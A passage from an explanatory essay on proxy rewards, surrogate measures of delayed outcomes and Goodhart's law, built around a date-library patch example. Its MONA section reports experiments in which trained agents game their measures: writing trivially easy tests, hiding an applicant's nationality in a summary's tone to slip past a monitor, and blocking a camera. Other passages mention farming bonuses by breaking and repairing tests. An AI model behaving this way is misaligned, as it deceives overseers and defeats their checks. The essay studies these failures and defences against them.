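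Small errors can also accumulate. If the estimated advantages are typically off by e, Jia and colleagues' bound allows the learned rule to fall short of the best by up to 2H√C × e, where H is the number of decisions and C is a state-action coverage coefficient. With 200 decisions, a coefficient of 2 and an error of only 0.001, the bound allows a shortfall of 0.57 on a scale where perfect success is 1.

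### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers were adding rewards for progress long before language models. The practice is called *reward shaping*, and in 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer assigns each situation a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, that expresses how promising the situation looks. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

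Over two steps, with the second discounted by γ as usual, the bonuses add up to

γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ²Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₁)

The potential of the middle situation cancels out. In a trajectory of any length, every intermediate potential cancels in the same way, so if the potential is zero at the end, the total bonus is −Φ(s₁). No action affects the starting situation, so the best action rule stays the same however bad the designer's guesses about promising situations are.

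Other bonuses can teach an agent to repeat actions without making progress. Suppose the library's agent has 100 actions to finish a patch and earns a reward of 10 for finishing. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 1 whenever a failing test starts to pass. The agent can now collect the bonus repeatedly by breaking and repairing the same test. The table compares this bonus with a potential equal to the number of passing tests, without discounting.

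| Action | Bonus for repairs only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Break a test | 0 | −1 |
| Repair it | +1 | +1 |
| One full loop | +1 | 0 |

Fifty loops earn 50 points under the first scheme, five times the reward for finishing the patch, and nothing under the second. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that every other form of bonus changes the best rule in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about the environment can't rely on any of them.

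Jia and colleagues' result depends on the same cancellation. If the designer uses the reference rule's values as the potential, the reward plus the bonus equals the advantage on average. Both guarantees concern the original reward, so if the agent can raise its test score by deleting tests, a potential-based bonus leaves that option as attractive as before.

### Agents that rate their own progress

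*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies step judgements to longer tasks. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of how the attempt is going. A positive assessment adds 0.1 to the reward and a negative one subtracts 0.1, while success at the task is worth 1. The researchers compared this with GRPO trained on the final result alone, and with a version in which the agent wrote assessments but they didn't affect the reward. The table shows success rates in per cent on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments.

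| Model and benchmark | Final result only | With written assessments | With assessments rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 81.3 | 89.8 |
| 1.7 billion, ScienceWorld | 42.6 | 49.3 | 52.1 |
| 1.7 billion, WebShop | 32.0 | 49.2 | 56.3 |
| 4 billion, ALFWorld | 86.7 | 91.4 | 96.9 |
| 4 billion, ScienceWorld | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.0 |
| 4 billion, WebShop | 71.9 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
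| 7 billion, ALFWorld | 83.6 | 92.2 | 95.3 |
| 7 billion, ScienceWorld | 64.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| 7 billion, WebShop | 65.6 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

The full method scored highest in every row, but in most rows writing the assessments helped more than rewarding them. The reward added between 0.8 and 8.5 percentage points. The ALFWorld and WebShop percentages are consistent with a test of 128 tasks, which would make the smallest gain a single task. The method doesn't divide credit among steps, because it adds up the assessments and gives every action in the attempt the same total. Its advantage over plain GRPO is that it can rank attempts that all failed.

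This bonus is not potential-based, and it can reward failure more than success. An agent that fails after 30 steps and rates every step positively collects 3 points, while one that succeeds in ten steps and also rates every step positively collects 2. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the assessments no weight for the first 40 training steps, raised the weight to its full value over the next ten, held it there for 20 and then reduced it towards zero, so that training ended on the real task reward.

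ALFWorld and WebShop tasks are fairly short, so this comparison can't show whether step judgements help as much in a 64-round software repair.

### Gaming the step judge

A process reward model is itself a proxy. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that agents trained directly on its scores learn to exploit its systematic quirks and score higher without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that checking final answers by program had removed the weaknesses of learned reward models, and that learned step judges bring them back at every step.

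Its remedy is to check steps by program too. Each operation declares what kind of input it takes and what kind of result it returns, and the program verifies that the result matches. An agent can't pass this check just by sounding convincing, but the check covers only what somebody declared. In the date library, it could confirm that a function returns a time of day but miss that the time is an hour wrong.

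Even an accurate judge of single steps may not solve the problem. Because later rewards also count towards an action's credit, an agent can learn to give up a little approval now to set up a larger undeserved reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this *multi-step reward hacking* in *MONA*. The undeserved reward requires at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone.

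### Training one step at a time

MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent learns to choose the action with the highest

immediate reward + expected later rewards

A MONA agent learns to choose the action with the highest

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer's approval is a forecast of how much an action will help the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. Later rewards don't count towards earlier actions, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a trick that would earn reward three steps later, unless the setup itself looks good to the overseer. The agent can still act with foresight, but that foresight comes from the overseer. Approval is also immediate, so training doesn't have to wait six months for the outcome.

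Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in three environments designed to reward undesired behavior. In each, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards, but only the ordinary agent's training credited early actions with later rewards.

**Writing tests, then code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote tests for a programming problem and earned a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as ones that all had the same right answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The set-up was less natural because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that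 training had something to improve.

**Deciding on loans.** The agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always determined the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the right decision 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances as healthy and raised doubts about an English applicant with identical figures. The monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's didn't change. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

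**Pushing boxes.** In a simple grid world with two boxes, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score with both. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With a horizon of one step, it did the task as intended, and with long horizons it blocked the camera. When they added noise to the overseer's forecasts, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

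The ordinary agents had step-level feedback too, but it didn't stop them. The protection came from cutting the link between early actions and later rewards, and a further experiment showed how easily a designer can restore that link. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast in the loan task with rollouts. A frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the result served as the approval. The agent went back to hiding the nationality because the frozen copy responded to the tone of the summary. The easiest source of step labels therefore gives no protection when the final measure is flawed.

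MONA also can't prevent a trick that takes a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The overseer has to catch this by inspecting the code, so each step must be small enough to inspect properly. The agent also still benefits from persuading the overseer that an action is better than it is.

### The overseer's foresight as a ceiling

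The main objection to MONA is that an agent trained on forecasts can't learn what the forecaster fails to see. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move, Move 37, that expert observers at first took for a blunder. An overseer would have disapproved of it, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be very unlikely to find such a move.

The objection applies generally to people judging steps. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design. A program can optimise a layout for power consumption and area without anybody understanding it, but a person judging the separate decisions would need detailed expertise. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) favoured step supervision for safety reasons, but they expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush" step supervision on performance unless somebody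 built tools to make it work at scale.

A MONA agent can outperform both its overseer and an agent that only imitates people, because judging a plan is easier than devising one. An overseer who could never have thought of a proof may still see that its next line is useful. The overseer can also get help from a research team or a prediction market, but each addition weakens the protection. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders betting on the loan agent's final score might spot the hidden nationality, expect a high score and bid the price up. The overseer would then approve the trick without knowing about it.

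How much the ceiling hurts the agent's performance depends on the quality of the final measure. In Go, the rules define winning perfectly, so restricting the agent to moves that people understand weakens it with no benefit. In the programming task, the unrestricted agent scored higher on the flawed measure, but the agent with the ceiling wrote better programs. Between these cases, the designer has to weigh losing good strategies that people can't understand against preventing strategies that only look good on the measure. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose tricks they considered detectable and limited in harm. They proposed it for later agents whose tricks people can't reliably detect.

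The date library example shows that MONA has a cost even when the task doesn't call for brilliance. An overseer would probably approve both the November and the December patch, since each looks like an improvement. A MONA agent would merge them and learn nothing directly from the failure in March. An agent trained on user failures would at least receive a penalty, though it would arrive late and be hard to trace to a particular patch. The MONA agent would learn only if the maintainers worked out what went wrong and then withheld approval from similar patches the following winter.

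## When can an early measurement stand in for a late outcome?

An overseer who approves a patch is forecasting from experience. The maintainers of the date library could forecast from data instead, such as the bug reports users send in the first two weeks after a merge. If those reports predict the failures of the first six months, the agent can learn from them 24 weeks sooner.

A *surrogate* is a proxy measured early to predict an action's effect on a later outcome. The idea comes from medicine, where a trial of a heart drug may measure cholesterol because heart attacks take years to appear. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard, under which knowing a patient's treatment must not help predict the outcome once the surrogate is known. Yang, Eckles and colleagues note in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) that a single measurement rarely meets this standard,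 but several together can do better because a treatment may work in more than one way.

### The surrogate index

Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed the *surrogate index*, which combines many early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. It uses treatments and early measurements from a new experiment whose outcomes aren't known yet. It also uses early measurements and outcomes from older records, which needn't include who received which treatment.

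Let S stand for the early measurements, X for what was known beforehand and Y for the outcome. The index is the average outcome in the old records among cases with the same S and X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The predicted effect of the treatment is then

average of μ(S, X) in the treated group − average of μ(S, X) in the control group

Suppose that, in the library's records, 50 per cent of patches with an early bug report went on to cause a serious failure, compared with 10 per cent of those without one. The maintainers now toss a coin to decide whether each new patch goes through simulated servers or a code review. After two weeks, 10 per cent of the patches from the simulated servers have an early report, and 30 per cent of those from the code review. The index predicts failure rates of

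simulated servers: 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%

code review: 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%

So the maintainers have an estimate of the difference, eight percentage points, after two weeks.

### Three assumptions and how they fail

The estimate is correct under three assumptions, which Hung and Chen (2026) review in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*:

- In the experiment, nothing hidden influences both the choice of treatment and the result.
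- Among cases with the same early measurements and background, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome. This is Prentice's standard, and it rules out any effect that bypasses the surrogate.
- The early measurements have the same relation to the outcome in the old records as in the experiment.

The maintainers would break the rule about hidden influences if they sent the riskiest patches to one of the two checks. Assigning patches by coin toss prevents this in the experiment, but hidden influences can still affect how early and late outcomes are related in the old records. In job training, for instance, ability may affect both who joins a programme and what they earn years later. The link between early and late earnings in the records then depends partly on who chose to join, so it may not hold in an experiment that assigns places at random.

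The clock fault affected the late outcome without affecting the surrogate. The December patch produced no early bug reports because the fault could not appear until the clocks changed. The index would have given it the same 10 per cent chance of failure as any other patch with no early reports. The maintainers could add a simulated clock change to the early measurements, but only if they anticipated this kind of fault. Hung and Chen point out that no statistical correction can recover an effect that bypasses the surrogate, because the treatment and the outcome never appear in the same dataset.

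Prentice's standard can fail even when no effect bypasses the surrogate. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, give the example of a streaming service where people with more free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel. In a similar case with invented numbers, suppose each weekly hour of free time adds one click and two percentage points to a user's chance of staying, while the clicks themselves have no effect. In the records, each extra click will go with two more points of retention. If a redesign adds two clicks for everyone, the index will predict a gain of four points, but the true gain will be zero. A user with 12 clicks under the redesign has only as much free time as a user with 10 under the old design, so among users with equal clicks, those under the redesign are less likely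 to stay.

The relation between an early measurement and a late outcome can also change over time. If the library's users once reported bugs on a public page but now have to create an account first, early reports will fall even if the patches are no better. An index built on the old records would rate every new patch too highly.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) looked for such violations in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If the second and third assumptions held and the relation were linear, the effect of a change on a metric should follow the same pattern over time as the metric's ordinary level. The two patterns differed, and chance alone would produce a difference that large in about 2 of every 100,000 tests.

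### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

A biased index may still rank two actions correctly. The worst case is the *surrogate paradox*, which *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) defines as a situation where a treatment looks beneficial on the surrogate but harms the outcome. Bibaut and colleagues describe how this could happen at a subscription service. In an invented example that shows the arithmetic, a website tries a new design on two kinds of users.

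| | Clicks, old design | Clicks, new design | Users who stay, old design | Users who stay, new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 loyal users | 10 each | 12 each | 80 | 80 |
| 20 wavering users | 2 each | 1 each | 10 | 5 |
| All 100 users | 8.4 on average | 9.8 on average | 90 | 85 |

Under the old design, users who click more are more likely to stay. A straight line through the two groups gives

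retention = 37.5% + 6.25% × clicks

At 9.8 clicks the line predicts that retention will rise from 90 to 98.75 per cent, but it actually falls to 85. The design draws extra clicks from people who would have stayed anyway and drives away people who were close to leaving.

Part of the error arises because the straight line predicts a 112.5 per cent chance of staying for a loyal user with 12 clicks. If the analyst makes a separate prediction for each user and caps it at 100 per cent, the forecast becomes 88.75 per cent, which is still too high but does show a fall. The rest of the error arises because the line's slope comes from comparing loyal users with wavering ones. The slope implies that losing a click lowers the chance of staying by 6.25 points, but for a wavering user the drop is 25 points.

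Hsiao and colleagues review several sets of conditions that exclude the paradox, including three that Wang and Taylor proposed in 2002. For a surrogate where higher is better, the following are enough:

- **An upward shift throughout.** Whatever threshold we pick, at least as large a share of the treated group as of the control group scores above it.
- **A rising relation.** In the control group, a higher surrogate goes with an equal or better average outcome.
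- **No hidden harm.** At any given level of the surrogate, treated people do at least as well on the outcome as untreated people.

The proof takes two steps. Write m₁(s) and m₀(s) for the average outcome at surrogate level s with and without treatment, and S₁ and S₀ for the surrogates in the two groups. Then

average of m₁(S₁) ≥ average of m₀(S₁) ≥ average of m₀(S₀)

The left inequality holds because there is no hidden harm. The right one holds because the treatment shifts the surrogate upwards and the relation between surrogate and outcome is increasing. The average outcome is therefore at least as good with treatment as without it.

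The website's design fails the upward-shift condition because the share of users with more than one click drops from 100 to 80 per cent. The team could have seen this without waiting for anyone to cancel if it had looked beyond the average number of clicks. The other two conditions are harder to check because they concern the outcome. An earlier study can support them, but the new study can't confirm that they still hold.

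The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows that a treatment can improve a surrogate and still increase deaths through a harm the surrogate doesn't measure. Heart-attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. CAST tested whether this saved lives by comparing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebo. It admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed in a preliminary phase, so the treatment had worked in every participant as judged by the surrogate. In results reported in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs should have prevented deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but there were 43 such deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

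Other drugs approved on the basis of early measurements have had mixed results. American regulators approved Jardiance for diabetes because it lowered blood glucose, and two years later a study found that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. They also approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared plaque from the brain. According to Hsiao and colleagues, later results showed no benefit to patients, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

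Extra heartbeats and clicks both predict the outcome well across individuals. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such *individual-level* surrogates from *trial-level* ones, where a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Choosing between treatments requires a trial-level surrogate, and establishing one takes data from many trials.

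When only one earlier study is available, Hsiao and colleagues propose asking how much the relation between surrogate and outcome would have to change for the treatment to be harmful. Their method generates many relations similar to the one in that study, applies each to the new surrogate data and counts how often the predicted effect is negative. If only drastic changes produce a negative effect, the paradox is unlikely. The analyst still has to decide how much change is plausible, and a modest allowance might have missed the harm in CAST, where the drug caused the deaths it was meant to prevent.

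### How often surrogates work

Online companies run thousands of experiments, so they can check surrogates far more often than medical researchers can. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 200 tests of personalisation algorithms at Netflix, with 1,098 variants in total. The outcome was a metric averaged over the 63 days after users entered the test. The index was a weighted sum of the same metric's values on the first 14 days. For each variant, they checked whether the index and the 63-day measurement led to the same conclusion (a significant gain, a significant loss or neither).

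The researchers report that the index and the 63-day results agreed about 95 per cent of the time. However, about 86.5 per cent of variants had a non-significant result on the index, compared with about 79 per cent at 63 days, so the two must have differed for at least 7.5 per cent of variants and can't have agreed for more than 92.5 per cent. A rule that always reported "no significant effect" would have agreed with the 63-day results 79 per cent of the time. Some agreement is also guaranteed because the first 14 days make up more than a fifth of the 63-day average.

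The figures for launch decisions are more informative. If Netflix launches every variant with a significant gain, the index has a precision of 79 per cent and a recall of 65 per cent. For every 100 variants that Netflix would launch using the 63-day measurement, it would launch 65 using the index and miss 35. It would also launch about 17 that it wouldn't launch using the longer measurement, although none of these had a significant loss at 63 days.

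Missing a third of the improvements may be acceptable, because shortening tests from two months to two weeks allows up to four times as many tests. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need only about 53 per cent more tests to find the same total gain. They assume that extra tests cost almost nothing and that the additional ideas are as good as the first ones.

A surrogate index can also train an action rule. Yang and colleagues used one at *The Boston Globe* to decide which digital subscribers should get a discount. The first experiment covered about 45,000 subscribers and cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks. The index predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading. When the actual long-term revenue became available, the researchers trained a second rule on it, which performed about as well as the first. They estimated that their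 approach would earn the newspaper $4–5 million more over three years than its existing practice. But the comparison between the two rules had little statistical power, according to a later review, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) is a review that grew out of a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. Microsoft had reported in 2012 that it couldn't find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Participants also found that the simplest surrogate, the early value of the metric they cared about, was often hard to improve on.

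More often, an effect changes in size over time. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily use rose by 7 per cent, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 per cent. At the radio service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double between two months and a year.

Where reversals do occur, they tend to involve content quality, heavy monetisation in games, or prices. A game can earn more this month by charging more aggressively and then lose the players. Sigerson and colleagues collected several reversals involving quality:

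| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only the more relevant notifications | People spend less time on Facebook | After a year, they spend more time than the control group |
| Facebook ranks posts with fewer quality signals for a random group of users | After a month, most measures of activity are higher, with about 0.4% more posts seen | After two years, overall activity is lower |
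| YouTube lowers the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time is down 0.5% | After three months, watch time is higher than in the comparison group |

In all three cases the worse product scored better on the early measurement. An agent trained on early activity would learn to send more notifications and promote more clickbait, and the harder it optimised, the more often it would choose actions for which early activity fails to predict the late outcome.

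The claim that reversals are rare also relies on selective evidence. Sigerson and colleagues admit that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies run few long experiments and tend to reserve them for major changes. They also usually stop a test early when the first results are very bad or very good, so nobody learns whether those results would have reversed.

### Learning the relation from past experiments

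Old records mislead when a hidden factor such as free time drives both the surrogate and the outcome. Past experiments can solve this problem, because random assignment gives the treated and control groups the same amount of free time on average. Bibaut and colleagues therefore look for a function h of the surrogate that satisfies

E[Y − h(S) | experiment] = 0

The average of h(S) has to match the average outcome in every past treatment group. In the simplest case, h is a straight line. Suppose one past experiment added one click and half a point of retention, another added two clicks and one point, and a third removed one click and half a point. The slope of h is then half a point per click, and the analyst can use it even if a fit to individual users' records gives two points per click.

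The method needs large experiments or a correction for chance. In a small experiment, the treated group may happen to contain more people with free time, and so show more clicks and better retention even if the treatment did nothing. Over many small experiments, these chance differences recreate the misleading relation that the method was supposed to avoid. Companies can see the problem by randomly relabelling users to create fake experiments. These have no real effects, yet the differences in clicks and retention between groups still move together. One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two halves and measure the effect on clicks in one half and on retention in the other, so that the chance differences in the two measurements are unrelated.

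Bibaut and colleagues' main example also assumes that an extra click has the same effect on retention however much free time a user has. If extra clicks make busy users more likely to stay but make no difference to idle ones, the average effect from past experiments may not apply to a new experiment that affects a different mix of users.

Workshop participants generally agreed that an index works only for experiments of the same type as those it was built on. An index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking. Hartog and colleagues try to address this by predicting the late effect only from past experiments whose early effects resemble those of the new one. They tested about 1,000 metrics at DoorDash, and for about 77 per cent, the 50 most similar experiments followed a significantly different pattern from the rest. But this approach needs many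 completed long experiments. Even a simple index needs at least as many completed experiments as it has early measurements, and Sigerson and colleagues report that many organisations have too few.

Researchers who have no past experiments can also use Hung and Chen's method, which corrects for the hidden factor with two kinds of indirect evidence. In job training, test scores from before the programme can reflect ability, and surveys afterwards can reflect motivation. For Job Corps, an American training programme, the method's estimates came close to the experimental results in set-ups where the ordinary index was biased. The correction works only if the test scores and surveys meet conditions that the data can't fully confirm, and it still assumes that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the surrogate.

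### Updating the forecast as evidence arrives

A surrogate index makes its prediction on a fixed day, such as day 14, but a podcast recommendation service gets new data about each listener every day. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed for Spotify that uses each piece of evidence as it arrives. The outcome is the number of days on which a listener plays a show in the 60 days after discovering it, so nobody has a complete record for a show released last week.

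The method uses complete records from older shows to estimate how engagement on each day relates to engagement on every other day. From these relationships, it forms initial estimates of a new show's engagement on each of the 60 days, along with how uncertain those estimates are and how they vary together. When data for the first few days arrive, the method updates the estimates and their uncertainty for all 60 days, including those that haven't happened yet.

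Suppose older shows averaged three active days per listener over 60 days, with a standard deviation of one day between shows, and first-week engagement had a correlation of 0.8 with the 60-day total. A new show's first-week engagement is one standard deviation above average, and the show has enough listeners to measure this precisely. Its expected total rises from 3 to 3.8 days, and the standard deviation of the uncertainty about that total falls from 1 to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 days.

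The method draws one plausible total for each show from the current probability distribution for that show, then recommends the show with the highest draw. This technique, called *Thompson sampling*, usually favours shows that look good but occasionally tries uncertain ones. If it ignored this uncertainty, the method might drop a good show after one bad week.

Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues measure the usefulness of early signals by the *value of progressive feedback*. It is the amount by which partial records reduce uncertainty about a show's true average, beyond what complete records already reveal. For the bell-shaped beliefs used here,

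value = ½ × ln(variance given only complete records / variance given partial records as well)

In the podcast example, the variance falls from 1 to 0.36 before any complete record exists, so the value is ½ × ln(1/0.36), or 0.51. The guaranteed limit on regret is then roughly

regret with progressive feedback ≤ e^(−value) × limit for a learner that waits for complete records

Here e^(−0.51) is 0.6, which is also the ratio of the two standard deviations. Early signals have to be quite strongly correlated with the late outcome to lower the limit much. With a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the factor is 0.87, so the limit falls by only 13 per cent. With a correlation of zero, the learner does no better than one that waits, and with a perfect correlation it learns as if there were no delay.

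The value doesn't depend on the learning method, because it is calculated assuming that every show has had listeners. So one can estimate it from old data and compare possible early signals before running anything. The actual learner collects less evidence, since it rarely recommends shows that look poor, but the proof shows that the limit still holds.

The researchers tested the method in a simulation with records from 200 real podcasts. They compared it with one method that waited for complete 60-day records and another that maximised the share of listeners who came back the day after discovering a show. The new method did only slightly worse than a hypothetical one that had all 60 days of data immediately. The method based on next-day returns fell further behind throughout, because more data couldn't correct its choice of target. When the researchers replaced one of 60 available shows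 every day, waiting for complete records was no better than using next-day returns, and the new method had less than half the regret of either.

Most of the gain came from the beliefs the method learned from older shows. When the researchers replaced these with uninformative beliefs, it did about as badly as the learner that waited. The method therefore depends on new shows resembling old ones, much as the surrogate index depends on a stable relation. Unlike a fixed index, it corrects its forecast for each show as data from later days arrives.

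*Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019) compares two networks that use early signals to predict late outcomes, such as whether a customer will finish an e-book, given whether they read a third of it within 24 hours. The first network relied on the early signal, while the second could still learn when the signal was uninformative. On two real datasets, the second network beat both the first and a forecaster that did not use early signals.

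Spotify then ran a two-month test on a shelf of podcast recommendations, involving hundreds of millions of users. The existing system had to wait 60 days to measure whether listeners stayed with a new show, and gave the show a default score until then. The new system, which estimated this from partial records, did substantially better, and Spotify adopted the method after this and later tests. Both systems always showed the highest-scoring shows and never deliberately tested uncertain ones, so the test supports the method's forecasting but not its Thompson sampling.

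### What a long experiment adds

Each of these methods still needs some complete outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that validating a surrogate index requires at least a few of them. The index's margin of error can't replace this validation. It covers chance variation in the early measurements but not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong, so it is often much narrower than the margin for the outcome itself.

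Long experiments also have problems. Companies often keep improving a product during the test, so the final result reflects a series of changes instead of the one they started with. A permanent change also keeps affecting users after the early measurements end, so part of its effect on the final outcome does not pass through the surrogate. An experiment that recruits people over two weeks will include more of the heaviest users, who may respond differently from those who visit once a month.

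The maintainers of the date library could randomly assign 400 patches to the two checks, which would take two months at their usual pace. They would then follow every patch for 26 weeks, recording early bug reports and eventual failures. If the index predicted that simulated servers would lower the failure rate by eight percentage points, and the actual reduction was about that size, the maintainers would have some reason to use the index again for similar checks.

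One such experiment can show that an index is bad, but it yields only one pair of early and late effects, which isn't enough evidence to build a new index. The maintainers can get more out of the experiment by storing everything they observe in the first two weeks, including crash logs, download counts and user questions. They can then test an index they think of next year against outcomes they already have. But if they try dozens of candidates on the same 400 patches, one will probably fit by luck, and they can find out which only by running another long experiment.

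## Why does optimising a proxy make it less reliable?

An early measurement can mislead people even if they only use it to forecast. Training an agent on the measurement adds a problem, because training reinforces anything that raises the number, including actions that don't improve the outcome. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

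David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant argued in 2018 that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains. An optimiser can select for noise in the proxy, move outside the range where the proxy tracks the outcome, or act on a correlation that isn't causal. An agent can also aim its behaviour at the measure itself. These mechanisms often occur together, but they need different remedies.

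### Selecting on noise

Suppose each patch for the date library has a merit X and a score M = X + Z, where Z is an error. X and Z are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the maintainers pick a patch with a high score m, how much merit should they expect it to have?

They know only the sum of X and Z. Because the two have the same distribution, nothing in the sum favours one over the other, so their expected values are equal. Those expected values have to add up to m, which gives

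E[X | M = m] = m/2

Half of the apparent gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for normal variables with unequal variances:

expected merit = m × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error has three times the variance of the merit, only a quarter of the gain is real.

Noise of this kind never makes further selection harmful. The best-scoring of 100 patches has an average score of 3.5 and an average merit of 1.8. With 10,000 patches, these averages rise to 5.4 and 2.7, so the selected patch is better on average, even though its score overstates its merit by more.

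*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest mechanism to correct for, because Bayes' rule gives the discount to apply to each score. The discount can change which patch is best when some scores are noisier than others. A patch that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected merit of 1.5. One that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected merit of 1.6, so it is the better pick.

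### When a few errors are enormous

The result is different if large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. As a rough approximation, suppose the scoring program is exact for 999 patches in 1,000, but adds a random number between a thousand and a million to the score of the remaining one.

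| Patches to choose from | Average merit of the winner, normal error | Average merit of the winner, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With ten patches, the nearly exact program gives better results than the noisy one. With 10,000, it almost certainly makes at least one huge error, and the maintainers pick the patch on which it makes the largest error. That patch is no better than one chosen at random.

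This happens only if the error's tail is heavier than the merit's. Heavy tails alone aren't enough, because the argument for "half" works whenever merit and error share a distribution with a finite average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the merit's, score and merit are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

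Developers often try to prevent such failures by penalising the agent for moving away from its starting rule. They measure the distance by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. To calculate it, they sample responses from the new rule, divide each one's probability under the new rule by its probability under the starting rule, and average the logarithms of these ratios. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors have heavy tails.

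A short calculation shows how. Suppose the starting model's responses have an error above t with probability 1/t², and that merit doesn't depend on the error. A new rule copies the old one, except that with probability p it draws a response whose error exceeds t. Then

gain in reward ≈ at least p × t

KL divergence ≤ p × ln(t²)

With t = 1,000,000 and p = 0.001, the reward rises by about 1,000 while the average merit stays the same, and the KL divergence is at most 0.028. A larger t allows more reward at an even smaller divergence, so no fixed penalty per unit of divergence can prevent this. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the bound on the divergence would be p × t, about as large as the gain in reward, and the penalty would work.

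Kwa and colleagues also showed that with light-tailed error, loosening the penalty lets the best rule reach arbitrarily high merit. They estimated the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails. Their warning about heavy-tailed error therefore applies mainly to other sources of reward, such as a program that occasionally awards a huge score because of a bug.

### Leaving the familiar range and mistaking the cause

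A proxy can fail even if it has no error on the examples used to build it. Suppose answers improve by one point for every 100 words up to 400 words, then get worse at the same rate. A reward model trained on answers of up to 300 words correctly learns that each extra 100 words is worth a point. It then gives an 800-word answer 8 points, although the answer is really worth zero. Ordinary sampling seldom produces such a long answer, but optimising the reward pushes answers towards that length. Gao and colleagues had seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

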